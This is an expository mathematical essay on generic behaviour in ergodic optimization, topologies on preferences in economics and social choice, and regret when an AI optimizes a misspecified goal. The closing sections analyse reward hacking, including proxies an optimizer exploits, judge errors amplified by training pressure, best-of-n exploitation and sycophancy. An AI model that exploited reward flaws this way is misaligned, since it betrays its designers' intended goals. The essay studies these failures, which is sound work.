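For continuous rewards under the maximum norm, the counterpart of the uniform distance on the ladder, Morris proved that a generic reward has exactly one maximizing measure, which has full support and zero entropy. The theorem requires the rule T to be either expanding, meaning that nearby states move apart by at least a fixed factor greater than 1 at each step, or Anosov, meaning that it stretches in some directions and contracts in others. Some orbit must also come close to every state, and the space must contain more than a single fixed point.

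Entropy measures how much new information each step gives someone who records the state only roughly. A periodic orbit has zero entropy, while spreading evenly under the doubling map gives one bit per step. The best behavior for a generic continuous reward therefore visits every region, but almost predictably.

Shinoda, Takahasi and Yamamoto (2024) describe who proved each part in *Ergodic optimization for continuous functions on non-Markov shifts*. Bousch and Jenkinson showed uniqueness and full support for expanding maps of the circle. Brémont showed uniqueness and zero entropy for systems in which periodic orbits can approximate every invariant measure and entropy satisfies a mild continuity condition. Morris combined the two results for systems in which separate pieces of orbit can be joined into one. In *Typical Ground States for Large Sets of Interactions*, van Enter and Miękisz (2020)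 use Morris's work to show that the generic best arrangement in lattice models from physics is not even quasiperiodic, so it has the regularity of neither a crystal nor a quasicrystal.

The other theorem concerns Lipschitz rewards, whose steepness is bounded. The Lipschitz norm of a function is its largest absolute value plus its steepest slope, so two rewards are close only if their values nearly agree and their difference is nowhere steep. In *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit*, Contreras (2013) proved that for any expanding map of a compact metric space, there is an open dense set of Lipschitz rewards that each have a single maximizing measure, supported on a periodic orbit. This is slightly stronger than genericity, because an open dense set is residual.

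Both theorems apply to the doubling map. A generic continuous reward favors an orbit that keeps returning to every part of the circle, while a generic Lipschitz reward favors a finite cycle that misses almost all of it. The claim that most reward functions make a system roam through all its states is therefore true for continuous rewards but false for Lipschitz ones.

### What a narrow spike can do

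The cosine shows where the difference comes from. Staying at 0 earns 1 per step. The cycle of period N that starts at 1/(2^N − 1) spends most of its time extremely close to 0, doubling its distance at each step, then makes one trip around the circle and returns. Over a whole period it earns about 3.4 less than staying at 0, and this shortfall hardly depends on N. With N = 400, the cycle's average is about 0.9915 per step.

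Raising the reward by 0.01 at each of the 400 states, with spikes narrow enough to leave the reward at 0 unchanged, brings the cycle's average reward to about 1.0015 per step, so staying at 0 is no longer best. In the maximum norm, this change has size 0.01. But one of the 400 states lies only 1/(2^400 − 1) from 0, so the spike there must rise by 0.01 over that distance, which requires a slope of more than 10^118.

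The trip around the circle can also pass through any finite list of regions. A detour adds a fixed amount to the loss in each period, so a long enough period makes the loss per step as small as one likes. This is roughly why full support is generic in the maximum norm. For each open region, the rewards whose maximizing measures all give that region a positive share form an open dense set, and countably many regions are enough to test for full support. Morris's more general theorem applies when the ergodic measures, those that are not mixtures of other invariant measures, can approximate every invariant measure. The maximizing measure of a generic continuous reward then has every property that is generic among invariant measures.

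In the Lipschitz norm, by contrast, a short proof shows that 0 remains favored in the long run after any change to the cosine whose slopes stay below 1.

- Call a state far if it is at least 1/4 away from 0. The cosine is at most 0 at such a state, so each visit to one costs at least 1 compared with staying at 0.
- Closer in, the map doubles the distance to 0. The steps that lead up to a far state at distance d are therefore at distances d/2, d/4, d/8 and so on. Together with d itself, these distances add up to at most 2d, which is at most 1.
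- A change with slopes of at most s can improve a state at distance d, relative to 0, by at most sd. It can therefore make up at most s for each visit to a far state.
- Any invariant measure other than staying at 0, or a mixture that includes it, comes from orbits that visit far states a positive share of the time. If s is below 1, these orbits lose more than they gain.

Hao, Koval and Li (2026), in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*, say a reward has the locking property when one periodic orbit is the unique best behavior for that reward and for every reward close enough to it in the Lipschitz norm.

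Long cycles are easier to dislodge than short ones. Jenkinson's survey gives a bound due to Bousch. For the doubling map and a reward whose steepest slope is 1, if the best behavior is a cycle of period N > 12, then some change with slopes of at most

12/(N − 12)

makes that cycle no longer best. At period 24 the bound is 1, as steep as the reward itself. It falls to 0.1 at period 132 and to 0.01 at period 1,212. The survey does not fix the slope of the reward, but the bound needs some such normalization, because multiplying a reward by 100 leaves its best cycle the same and makes the changes that the cycle can withstand 100 times as large.

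The hard part of Contreras's theorem is showing that rewards with a locked cycle are dense. The perturbation method goes back to Yuan and Hunt. The first step is to find a stretch of a nearly optimal orbit that almost returns to its starting point and whose states are otherwise far apart compared with the remaining gap. Closing the gap gives a cycle, and subtracting a small multiple of the distance to this cycle from the reward penalizes every other behavior. The penalty has a small slope, so it is a small change in the Lipschitz norm. Contreras showed that if no suitable stretch existed, the maximizing measure would have positive entropy. Morris had already ruled this out for generic Lipschitz rewards.

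### The set of rewards and the distance between them

On the ladder, only the topology changed, while the set of goals stayed the same. Going from Morris's theorem to Contreras's changes both the topology and the set of rewards, which shrinks from all continuous functions to the Lipschitz ones. The effects of these two changes are easy to confuse.

Lipschitz functions are meager among the continuous functions on the circle under the maximum norm. For each whole number k, the functions with slopes of at most k form a closed set, which is nowhere dense by the same zigzag argument as in Wilson's example. Every Lipschitz function belongs to one of these countably many sets. Lipschitz functions are also dense, so they are both meager and dense, like the rational numbers within the real numbers. A theorem about generic continuous rewards could therefore be false for every Lipschitz reward.

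Morris's theorem is an example of this. A standard result for an expanding map and a Lipschitz reward f with highest average β provides a Lipschitz function φ such that, at every state,

f(x) + φ(x) − φ(T(x)) ≤ β.

Along an orbit, the φ terms cancel except at the two ends, so they do not affect long-run averages. The reward averages β under a maximizing measure, so equality must hold throughout the measure's support. If the measure has full support, equality holds at every state, so the reward averages β along every orbit and every invariant measure is maximizing. A Lipschitz reward therefore cannot have a unique maximizing measure with full support unless the system has only one invariant measure.

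So the theorems do not contradict each other, since the rewards that are generic in Morris's theorem are all outside the space that Contreras studied. These rewards are also hard to find. In 2017 Jenkinson listed it as an open problem to construct even one continuous reward, for an expanding or Anosov system, whose unique maximizing measure has full support.

Changing only one of the two choices gives different results. If we keep the Lipschitz rewards but measure distance by the maximum norm, the sets of functions with slopes of at most k are still nowhere dense, because the zigzags are Lipschitz. These sets cover the whole space, so the space is meager in itself and every property counts as generic. If we keep all continuous rewards but use the Lipschitz norm, capped at 1, then two rewards whose difference is not Lipschitz are at distance 1. The space splits into disjoint open pieces, one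 of which consists of the Lipschitz rewards. On that piece a periodic orbit is generically best, so full support cannot be generic on the whole space.

Some conclusions hold in both settings. Contreras cites a theorem that a generic reward has a unique maximizing measure in any Baire space of rewards that is dense in the continuous functions and whose topology includes every open set of the maximum norm. Zero entropy is also generic in both settings, but the support of the maximizing measure differs. *Maximizing Families and Typical Periodic Optimization for Almost Additive Sequences* (2026) warns that a generic uniqueness result in the uniform topology does not supply an open dense set in the Lipschitz topology or make the maximizing measure periodic.

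Density is an even weaker guide to what is typical. Shinoda proved that, for a large class of symbolic systems, the continuous rewards with uncountably many maximizing measures of full support and positive entropy are dense. Every ball in the maximum norm then contains such rewards, as well as rewards with a unique maximizing measure of full support and rewards for which a cycle is best.

### Rougher and smoother rewards

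Hölder and Dini rewards lie between Lipschitz and arbitrary continuous rewards in roughness. A Hölder reward changes over a distance d by at most a constant times some fixed positive power of d. On expanding systems, a periodic orbit is typically best for Hölder rewards, as it is for Lipschitz ones. A Dini reward satisfies a weaker condition: the largest changes over distances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum. *Typical periodic optimization and freezing phase transition* (Jiang, Li and Sun, 2026) shows that typical periodic optimization fails for Dini rewards, not just for arbitrary continuous ones, and that non-periodic behavior can be stably optimal for them.

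The Yuan–Hunt method is harder to apply to smoother rewards because its penalty, a multiple of the distance to a cycle, has a sharp corner at each state of the cycle. Rounding off the corners does not help much if the norm also counts curvature, because a bump of height h and width w has a slope of about h/w but a second derivative of about h/w². Gao and colleagues found another method for expanding circle maps that are real analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them near each point, as is true of the doubling map. For these maps, they prove that among rewards with r continuous derivatives, where r is any positive whole number or infinity, every reward in an open dense set has a single maximizing measure, which lies on a periodic orbit. The same holds for a residual set of expanding circle maps with r continuous derivatives, but they leave open whether it holds for all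 such maps when r is 2 or more.

Gao and colleagues also proved that in a generic family of such rewards with finitely many adjustable parameters, almost every choice of parameters gives a reward for which a cycle is best. Hao and colleagues then proved a version of the Hunt–Ott conjecture, showing that the Lipschitz rewards with the locking property are prevalent for systems of symbol sequences that avoid a finite list of forbidden blocks. Prevalence is a substitute for "probability 1" in infinite-dimensional spaces. A set S of rewards is shy if a random perturbation g can be drawn from a compact set so that, for every reward f, the sum f + g lands in S with probability zero. A set is prevalent if its complement is shy.

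Here the topological and probabilistic senses of "almost all" agree, though Wilson's residual set of length zero shows that they don't always. Prevalence also depends on the space. Lipschitz functions, for example, are shy among continuous ones. If h is continuous but not Lipschitz, we can add t times h to any continuous function f, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sum is Lipschitz for at most one value of t, because if it were Lipschitz for two, the difference between the two sums would be a nonzero multiple of h, and h would be Lipschitz too. The results of Gao and of Hao and their colleagues therefore give no probability for a randomly perturbed continuous reward.

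### A system in which no cycle is best

Even for Lipschitz rewards under the Lipschitz norm, what the generic reward favors depends on the system. Huang and colleagues study shift spaces, in which a state is an infinite sequence of symbols and each step deletes the first symbol, much as the doubling map deletes the first binary digit. Two sequences that agree on exactly their first n symbols are α^n apart, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

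Contreras's theorem covers shift spaces defined by a finite list of forbidden blocks. Huang and colleagues extend it to every sofic shift, meaning the set of sequences read along paths through a finite labeled graph. One example is the set of 0-1 sequences with an even number of 0s between any two 1s. For a general shift space, they prove that a typical Lipschitz reward has a maximizing measure that either is periodic or is supported on the Markov boundary, a smaller shift space inside the original one. The boundary is empty for sofic shifts. If periodic optimization is typical on the boundary, it is typical on the whole space.

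Their counterexample has a boundary that contains no periodic orbits. It is built from the blocks 0, 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on, where each block comes from the previous one by replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. These blocks are the beginnings of the Morse sequence, an infinite sequence that never becomes periodic. The states are the sequences made of such blocks separated by a new symbol, a star, together with all sequences obtained from these by deleting initial symbols and taking limits. The limits include the Morse shift, a set of star-free sequences that contains no periodic orbit.

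Let the reward be minus the distance to the Morse shift, so that staying in the Morse shift earns 0 and anything else earns less. Every periodic orbit contains stars, and each star lowers the total reward by 1 when it reaches the front of the sequence. A change to the reward could offset this only through differences between the blocks and the Morse shift. But the blocks match the Morse shift so closely that a change with slopes of at most s gains at most s(1 + α)/(1 − α) from a block and its star together, however long the block is. If s is below (1 − α)/(1 + α), the gain is less than 1, so the periodic orbit still earns less than staying in the Morse shift.

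With α = 1/2, no reward within a Lipschitz distance of 1/3 of this one has a periodic orbit as its best behavior. These rewards form an open ball, so the rewards for which a periodic orbit is best are not dense in the Lipschitz topology, although periodic orbits can approximate every invariant measure of the system.

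## Closeness of preferences rather than of numbers

All the distances used so far compare numbers, and those numbers are partly arbitrary. The functions u and 2u + 3 express the same goal, but if u is never negative, they differ by at least 3 everywhere. Restricting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 does not remove the problem. Multiplying the utility function "the more the better" by 1/2 leaves the goal unchanged, yet the uniform distance between the two functions is 1/2. If closeness is meant to be closeness of goals, that distance should be zero, which is why some distances between reward functions ignore rescaling.

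### Goals up to rescaling and shift

The most direct remedy is to treat all the functions au + b, with a > 0, as one goal. A set of goals is then open when the utility functions that express those goals form an open set. This is the quotient topology.

In this topology, every open set that contains the indifferent goal, which values all outcomes equally, also contains every other goal. This is because, for any bounded u, the functions u/2, u/3, u/4, ... express the same goal as u and converge uniformly to the constant function 0, which expresses indifference. But the goal "exactly ten units" has neighborhoods that do not contain the indifferent goal. No distance function can reproduce this, since it would have to put the indifferent goal at distance zero from every other goal. Leaving out the indifferent goal solves the problem, and any two of the remaining goals then have neighborhoods that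 do not overlap.

Another remedy is to represent each goal by a single utility function, shifted and rescaled so that its infimum is 0 and its supremum is 1. With finitely many outcomes, or under the uniform distance, a small change in a non-constant function makes only a small change in its rescaled version. This fails in the pointwise topology on the infinite ladder. For each k above 10, let goal k assign utility 1 to rung 10, 100 to rung k and 0 to the rest. These functions converge pointwise to "exactly ten units". Their rescaled versions give rung 10 a utility of 0.01, and so does the limit of those versions, whereas "exactly ten units", which rescaling leaves unchanged, gives it 1. Fixing the utilities of two reference outcomes instead is continuous, but it works only for goals that rank those outcomes in the chosen order.

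After rescaling, insatiable goals are still residual in the pointwise topology, because a generic goal there already has infimum 0 and supremum 1. They are also still nowhere dense in the uniform topology, because a small change can give a goal a clear best outcome while keeping its infimum at 0 and its supremum at 1.

### Rankings of certain outcomes

Rescaling and shifting are the only changes to u that always preserve preferences among gambles. If all that matters is how an agent ranks outcomes that are certain, any increasing transformation of u expresses the same goal. The utilities n and 1 − 1/n then represent the same ranking, although only the first is unbounded, so it no longer makes sense to ask whether a generic goal is bounded. Insatiability is still meaningful because it only requires that every outcome have a better one.

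The uniform result about insatiable goals does not carry over so easily, because it depends on margins between utilities. Suppose an agent likes ten units best and otherwise prefers more to less. Let f and g both give rung 10 a utility of 1, and let them give every other rung n the utilities

f(n) = (1 − 1/n)/2 and g(n) = 1 − 1/n.

Both functions express this ranking. No uniform change smaller than 1/4 makes f insatiable, but lowering rung 10 by any amount makes g insatiable. The two agents differ only in how they treat risk. Given a choice between a million units for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of ten units and a 40% chance of one, the agent with f takes the gamble and the agent with g does not. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine whether a goal has a best outcome that stays best under small changes.

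Economists usually perturb utility functions to test whether a model's predictions are stable, even though they care about the preferences those functions represent. In *Final topology for preference spaces*, Schenone (2020) looks for the topology on preferences under which a prediction is continuous in preferences exactly when it is continuous in the utilities that represent them. If utilities have the pointwise topology, a basic open set of preferences contains all those that agree with a finite list of strict comparisons, such as "rung 12 over rung 3" and "rung 40 over rung 12".

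Total indifference causes trouble here too, because it contains no strict comparisons and so its only neighborhood is the whole space. Leaving it out is no longer enough, since partial indifference causes a similar problem. The ranking "at least ten units" places every rung from 10 upward above every rung below 10 and leaves all other pairs tied. "The more the better" agrees with all those strict comparisons, so it lies in every neighborhood of "at least ten units". A sequence of agents who all want as much as possible therefore converges to an agent who is satisfied with ten units.

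Insatiability is generic in this topology for much the same reason as under pointwise closeness of utilities. A finite list of comparisons leaves some rung unmentioned, and that rung can be moved to the top. Genericity is meaningful here because the space of rankings is a Baire space. It inherits this property from the space of all real-valued utilities, since the map from utilities to rankings is continuous and sends open sets to open sets.

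A preference is strict if it has no ties. Schenone shows that a space containing all strict preferences can separate every two of its members by disjoint neighborhoods only if it contains no preferences with ties. But without ties, no strict ranking can change continuously into another, because an agent would have to pass through a tie to swap two outcomes. Schenone adds that every strict preference is isolated, with no others nearby, but this is true only when there are finitely many outcomes. On the infinite ladder, every neighborhood of a strict ranking contains others that reorder the rungs not on the list.

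Ties are less of a problem if the outcomes have a topology. Schenone can then separate all continuous preferences that have no gaps and are locally strict. A gap is a pair of outcomes, one better than the other, with nothing ranked between them. Local strictness means that near any tied pair there is a pair without a tie, which rules out plateaus like the one in "at least ten units". This requires outcomes to have other outcomes close by, as continuous amounts of a resource do. No preference on the ladder is locally strict, because each rung is isolated.

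### Closed convergence and Kannai's metric

Economists had been defining closeness of preferences long before this, mainly to study markets with many traders. Gérard Debreu's "Neighboring Economic Agents" (1969) treats a preference as a set of pairs (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y. Two preferences are close if every pair in each set lies near some pair in the other. Debreu assumed a compact space of outcomes. Werner Hildenbrand extended the idea to unbounded spaces by adding a single point at infinity, and called the result the topology of closed convergence. All very distant pairs are near that point, and therefore near one another, so disagreements about them hardly affect how close two preferences are.

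Under closed convergence, a sequence of rankings on the ladder converges when each pair of rungs eventually has the same relation as in the limit, including ties. "The more the better" is no longer in every neighborhood of "at least ten units", because some neighborhoods contain only rankings that tie rungs 10 and 11. But insatiable rankings are still residual, for the same reason as before. Closed convergence, the economists' standard topology, therefore gives the same answer on the ladder as pointwise closeness of utilities.

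Yakar Kannai's metric of 1970 makes the discounting of distant outcomes explicit. Castro, Dakhlia and Gothen (2008), in *Direct perturbations of aggregate excess demand*, state it for bundles of L goods and for consumers who always prefer more and whose indifference curves are strictly convex. To give each preference exactly one utility function, take a bundle x and find the bundle with equal amounts of every good that the consumer likes just as much. The length of that bundle is u(x). The distance between two preferences is then

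max over x of |u₁(x) − u₂(x)| / (1 + |x|²),

where |x| is the length of x.

With two goods, u(x) is at most √2 |x|, because a bundle with |x| units of each good contains at least as much of both as x does. A disagreement about a bundle of length R can therefore add at most √2 R/(1 + R²) to the distance. This bound is about 0.71 for R = 1, 0.14 for R = 10 and 0.0014 for R = 1,000. Without the square, the denominator would be 1 + R and the bound would approach √2 as R grew, so disagreements about large bundles could add as much to the distance as disagreements about small ones.

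Castro and colleagues use the same kind of bound to prove that Kannai's metric gives the topology of uniform closeness on every bounded region. Utilities must nearly agree throughout each such region, however large, but they need not nearly agree on all bundles at once. Like a weighted distance whose weights tend to 0, the metric allows large differences on very large bundles. For example, two consumers could agree about all bundles up to length 1,000 and be less than 0.0015 apart, even if one of them comes to care almost entirely about the first good beyond that length.

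In a market this is reasonable. At given positive prices, a consumer can afford only a bounded set of bundles, and Castro and colleagues prove that a small change in preferences then produces only a small change in demand. Their proof requires utilities to be close only on the budget set, so preferences about unaffordable bundles are irrelevant. The result does not cover an agent whose budget can grow without limit. The metric also cannot compare goals on the ladder, because the ladder has only one good, and all consumers who always prefer more of a single good have the same ranking.

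Back (1986), in *Concepts of similarity for utility functions*, shows that closeness of utilities on compact sets corresponds to closed convergence of preferences, even for agents who choose from different sets. The correspondence relies on Levin's theorem about representing preferences continuously by utilities. Kannai constructs such a representation explicitly, using equal-amount bundles. Back also describes a coarser topology, with fewer open sets, under which demand is still upper hemicontinuous. This means that if preferences and chosen bundles both converge, the limiting bundle is a best choice for the limiting preference.

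### Which sets of preferences are small

*The questionnaire topology on some spaces of economic preferences* (Redekop, 1993) uses a topology named after the idea of a finite questionnaire. Each basic open set consists of all preferences that give the same strict answers to finitely many questions of the form "do you prefer x to y?" Schenone uses the same kind of sets, but Redekop considers only continuous, monotonic preferences over bundles of goods, where monotonic means that more of every good is better. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) reports that on this class the questionnaire topology coincides with both Kannai's topology and the topology of closed convergence.

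Redekop used it to study Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a social one. Arrow required three things of such a rule:

- If everyone prefers x to y, so does society.
- The social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No individual is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

With at least three alternatives and no restriction on individual rankings, no rule meets all three requirements. Some restricted sets of preferences do allow such a rule, but Redekop's *Social welfare functions on restricted economic domains* (1991) shows that these sets must be small. If people rank bundles of two or more public goods, and everyone's preferences come from the same set of continuous, monotonic preferences, a rule can meet the requirements only if that set is nowhere dense in the questionnaire topology.

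The proof works because a utility can change slightly at any bundle without changing the answers to a finite questionnaire. Le Breton and Weymark start with a utility U that fits the answers and choose ε small enough that raising its values by up to ε leaves every answer unchanged. Around any bundle x, there is a region in which U stays within ε/9 of U(x). They take three bundles a, b and c in that region, none of which has at least as much of every good as another. They then add to U a continuous function that never decreases as amounts grow and that equals 2ε/3 at a, ε/3 at b and 0 at c. The new differences of ε/3 outweigh the old ones, which are at most 2ε/9, so a now ranks above b and b above c. The same method gives any other strict order of the three. Arrow's theorem then yields a dictator for each small region, and because the regions overlap, it must be the same person everywhere.

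A similar change shows that convex preferences are nowhere dense in this topology. Convexity, a standard assumption in economics, means roughly that consumers like mixtures, so the midpoint of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. Whatever answers the questionnaire already contains, one can add two more that place some midpoint below both of its endpoints. Together, the answers define a smaller open region that contains no convex preferences. Economists assume convexity for other reasons, and the fact that convex preferences are topologically negligible is no evidence that consumers lack them.

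Redekop's main theorem therefore does not apply directly to convex preferences. Other methods show that the full class of convex preferences still allows no rule that meets Arrow's conditions, so a class must be nowhere dense to allow such a rule, but being nowhere dense is not enough. Redekop also proved theorems for narrower classes. Some of these use the term "near-open" for a set that has the same closure as some open set. The closure of a set is the set together with all the points it approaches.

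| Preferences allowed | Topology | Sets too large for Arrow's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous and monotonic, two or more public goods | Questionnaire topology on this class | Any set that is not nowhere dense |
| Also strictly monotonic and convex | Questionnaire topology within the narrower class | Any near-open set |
| Given by finitely many parameters | Ordinary topology on the parameters | An open set of parameters in three or more dimensions |

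The last row comes from *Social welfare functions on parametric domains* (1993), which also assumes monotonicity and some regularity. The number of dimensions matters. Le Breton and Weymark describe a rule for two goods when everyone has increasing linear preferences, so that each person's indifference curves are parallel straight lines. Society adopts the preference of the person whose lines have the median slope. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's requirements on the entire class of such preferences, so a domain that allows such a rule need not be a small subset of the class. With three or more goods, no rule satisfies all the requirements on the entire class.

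### The dispute over closed convergence

A separate line of work in social choice replaced Arrow's second requirement with continuity. Around 1980, Graciela Chichilnisky proved that, for certain spaces of smooth preferences, no continuous rule can be both anonymous and unanimous. A rule is anonymous if it doesn't matter who holds which preference, and unanimous if it returns any preference that everyone shares.

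The simplest case has two people with linear preferences over points in a plane. Each preference is the direction in which utility rises fastest, so the preferences form a circle. If both people start with the same direction and turn it once around the circle together, unanimity makes the social direction turn once too. By continuity, the total number of social turns is the same if one person makes a full turn before the other starts. By anonymity, each person's turn then causes the same whole number of social turns. Twice a whole number cannot equal 1, so no continuous rule satisfies both unanimity and anonymity.

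The argument depends on the shape of the space of preferences. If people instead rank points by distance from an ideal point, a rule can average the ideal points, and this rule is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. According to *Topological social choice* (Lauwers, 1999), such rules exist for every number of people exactly when the space of preferences is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself, as a plane can but a circle can't.

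Contractibility depends on the topology, and Michel Le Breton and José Ramón Uriarte argued in 1990 that Chichilnisky had chosen the wrong one. They wanted to include preferences with critical points, where the slope of utility is zero in every direction, as at a peak. Using the closed convergence topology, they obtained two results in which a rule was possible. They defended this topology on the grounds that it was popular in the theory of markets.

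Baigent and Huang (1990), in *Topological Social Choice*, replied that popularity does not justify a topology. They traced the popularity of closed convergence to Hildenbrand's theorem that it is the weakest topology that separates different preferences and makes demand upper hemicontinuous. The underlying idea is that consumers who make similar choices from every budget must have similar preferences. In social choice theory, however, individuals don't choose from budgets, and a person's ranking may express a judgment about society that no individual choice reveals. Baigent and Huang found the smooth topologies no better justified for social choice. They also doubted that any topology could capture closeness of preferences directly, since nobody had found axioms that single one out.

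This seems right as a criticism of adopting a topology because it is standard. Even for markets, upper hemicontinuity of demand does not by itself single out closed convergence, since Back's coarser topology also preserves it. Hildenbrand's theorem also requires that different preferences be separable.

Chichilnisky (1991) defended the topological approach in *Social choice and the closed convergence topology*. The paper proves that three spaces of preferences, in which every preference has a single peak, are contractible under both closed convergence and the smooth topology. On these spaces, the disputed choice of topology therefore does not affect whether a rule exists. Chichilnisky also wrote that an example by Le Breton and Uriarte was erroneous. *Continuous social aggregation* raises the possibility that social preferences might need a different topology from individual ones. This would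 matter because a rule is more easily continuous when the topology on its outputs has fewer open sets.

Baigent and Huang preferred a distance that John Kemeny and Laurie Snell had derived from axioms. It counts the pairs of alternatives that two rankings order differently. With finitely many alternatives, it needs no utilities and no topology on the outcomes. On the infinite ladder the count can be infinite. For example, "exactly ten units" and "exactly eleven units" disagree about how rung 10 compares with each rung from 12 upward. Capping the count at 1 doesn't help, because it puts any two different rankings at distance 1. Giving each pair of rungs m and n the weight 1/2^(m+n) keeps the total finite, but it produces the topology of closed convergence, in which insatiable rankings are generic.

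## Closeness measured by regret

Kannai's metric suits a market because consumers a small distance apart make similar purchases. For an AI whose goal differs from the intended one, a comparable metric would count two goals as close when an agent that optimizes one loses little by the standard of the other. If the designers intended u and the AI optimizes v, this loss, called regret, is the highest value of u among the available outcomes minus the value of u at the outcome the AI picks.

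A simpler test would be whether the two goals ever conflict. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a proxy reward is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. Nearly every proxy is hackable. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) recall a theorem in *STARC* that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies the same. But a proxy can be hackable whether or not the resulting policy does any harm, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. Regret is more informative because it measures how large the loss is.

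### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose u and v differ by at most e on every outcome. Let x be the best available outcome according to u, and let y be the AI's choice, so that v(y) ≥ v(x). Then

u(x) − u(y) = [u(x) − v(x)] + [v(x) − v(y)] + [v(y) − u(y)] ≤ e + 0 + e = 2e.

This bound holds for any set of available outcomes. It also holds for gambles, because expected utilities then differ by at most e too. The factor of 2 is necessary. If u gives two outcomes 0.51 and 0.49, and v gives both 0.50, then e is 0.01, and an AI maximizing v may choose the second outcome and lose 0.02 as measured by u. An AI with an insatiable goal has no best outcome, but if it chooses one whose value under v is within t of the supremum, its regret is at most 2e + t.

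With reward functions the errors accumulate. Suppose the agent discounts at rate g, so that a reward k steps ahead counts g^k times as much as one now. If two reward functions differ by at most e at every step, the totals they assign to any policy differ by at most

e(1 + g + g² + ...) = e/(1 − g),

and the regret is at most 2e/(1 − g). For e = 0.01 and g = 0.99, this is 2.

Whether a loss of 2 is large depends on how far apart the best and worst policies are in the environment. Rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to as much as 100 at this discount rate, and a loss of 2 is small if the policies' returns span most of that range. But if the best policy earns 51.5 and the worst earns 50, the bound does not rule out even the worst policy.

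### Errors that are small on average

Closeness on average gives no comparable bound on regret. In the earlier example, two goals differ by one millionth on average because they assign opposite extremes to one of a million outcomes. Suppose that outcome is a disaster, which u values at 0 and v values at 1, and that both goals give the other outcomes the same values, ranging from 0.5 to 0.9. An AI that maximizes v and can reach every outcome will choose the disaster, because v ranks it first, and its regret measured by u is 0.9.

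Another goal might wrongly give 0 to a single outcome worth 0.6. Its average error is of the same order, but its regret is zero because the AI would not have chosen that outcome even if the goal had valued it correctly. An AI that maximizes its goal tends to choose outcomes the goal overestimates, while the average error counts overestimates and underestimates equally.

A small enough average error still guarantees low regret. Regret depends on the errors on only two outcomes, and the sum of those errors is at most a million times the average, so guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 requires an average error of at most 10⁻⁸.

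In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that in reinforcement learning, a sufficiently low expected error on the data distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward function to meet that level and still lead to high regret. Similar failures can occur even when training penalizes departures from an initial policy, as is usual for language models.

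*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) presents a stylized model of how such an error grows. In it, training against an automated judge multiplies the probability of each output by exp(β × score) and then rescales, where β is the optimization pressure. Good outputs have a true value and a score of 0. Bad outputs have a true value of −1, but the judge gives them a positive score. If that score is 1 and the original model produces a bad output once in a million times, the judge's mean squared error on the original model's outputs is only four millionths. After training, the share of bad outputs is about 2% at β = 10, 50% at β = 13.8 and 99.8% at β = 20.

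Their general theorem bounds the regret, net of the penalty for leaving the original model, by the product of β/2, the variance of the judge's remaining error on a sample of checked outputs, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is large when some output is much more common under the trained model, or under models between it and the ideal one, than in the checked sample. Measuring the judge's error on outputs that the trained model will not produce therefore gives little information about regret.

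The number of labels needed can depend heavily on how the outputs are sampled. Suppose there are 1,000 bad outputs with a total probability of 0.001, and each expert label corrects the judge only on the output that was labeled. By their formulas, 1.8 million labels on the original model's own outputs would, with 95% probability, leave enough errors for strong optimization to exploit. If the sample instead came from a distribution designed to cover every model that training might plausibly produce, about 20,000 labels would fix every error with 95% probability. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with samples of the second kind reduced reward hacking, while ordinary samples did not.

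### What the agent can reach

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who ranks three states A > B > C and an agent that has learned A > C > B. As long as the agent can reach A, its regret is zero. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favorite.

The same thing can happen because an agent gains options. Suppose the designers want as many units as possible up to 1,000 but consider any larger total worthless, so that u(n) = n/1000 up to rung 1,000 and 0 above it. The AI always prefers more units, so if it can reach rungs 1 to N, it goes to rung N. For every N up to 1,000 this is what the designers want, but at N = 1,001 the regret jumps from 0 to 1. Nobody could have detected the difference by watching an agent that could reach only the first 1,000 rungs, because the two goals rank those rungs identically.

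More search has a similar effect even if the set of possible outputs stays fixed. In best-of-n sampling, a model generates n responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a lower bound showing that regret can be as large as ε√n, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose every response is worth d, except for one in n, which is worthless but scores slightly above d. The root-mean-square error ε is then about d/√n. Among n samples, at least one worthless response appears about 63% of the time, and the reward model then ranks it first. The expected loss is about 0.63d, or 0.63ε√n. With ε = 0.01, that is about 0.06 for a hundred samples and 0.63 for ten thousand. But the winner beats a fresh sample on the reward model's scores with probability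 n/(n + 1), so the measured results keep improving as n grows.

A reward error in very few transitions can also do great damage if the agent can visit those transitions often. For one of its tests, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds proxies that add a bonus to three transitions, chosen because a poor policy visits them often. The policies that are optimal under three such proxies fall at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return. These proxies are designed to produce bad results, so the figures don't indicate how often such errors arise by accident.

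Adding the same constant to every output's score can shift a scoring function by any numerical distance without changing which outputs win, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Wahi also argues that the distance an optimizer moves from its starting policy cannot rank methods by their vulnerability, because an optimizer may move far while staying where the evaluator is accurate, or move a short way and concentrate on a nearby flaw.

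### Small regret and large changes in behavior

Regret is continuous because the 2e bound forces it to zero as v approaches u uniformly. The AI's choice need not converge in the same way. Suppose the intended goal is "at least ten units". Lowering the utility of every rung except the millionth by 0.001, but not below 0, produces a goal whose only best outcome is a million units. The regret is zero because the intended goal gives ten units and a million the same utility, but an AI that could have chosen ten units must now choose a million.

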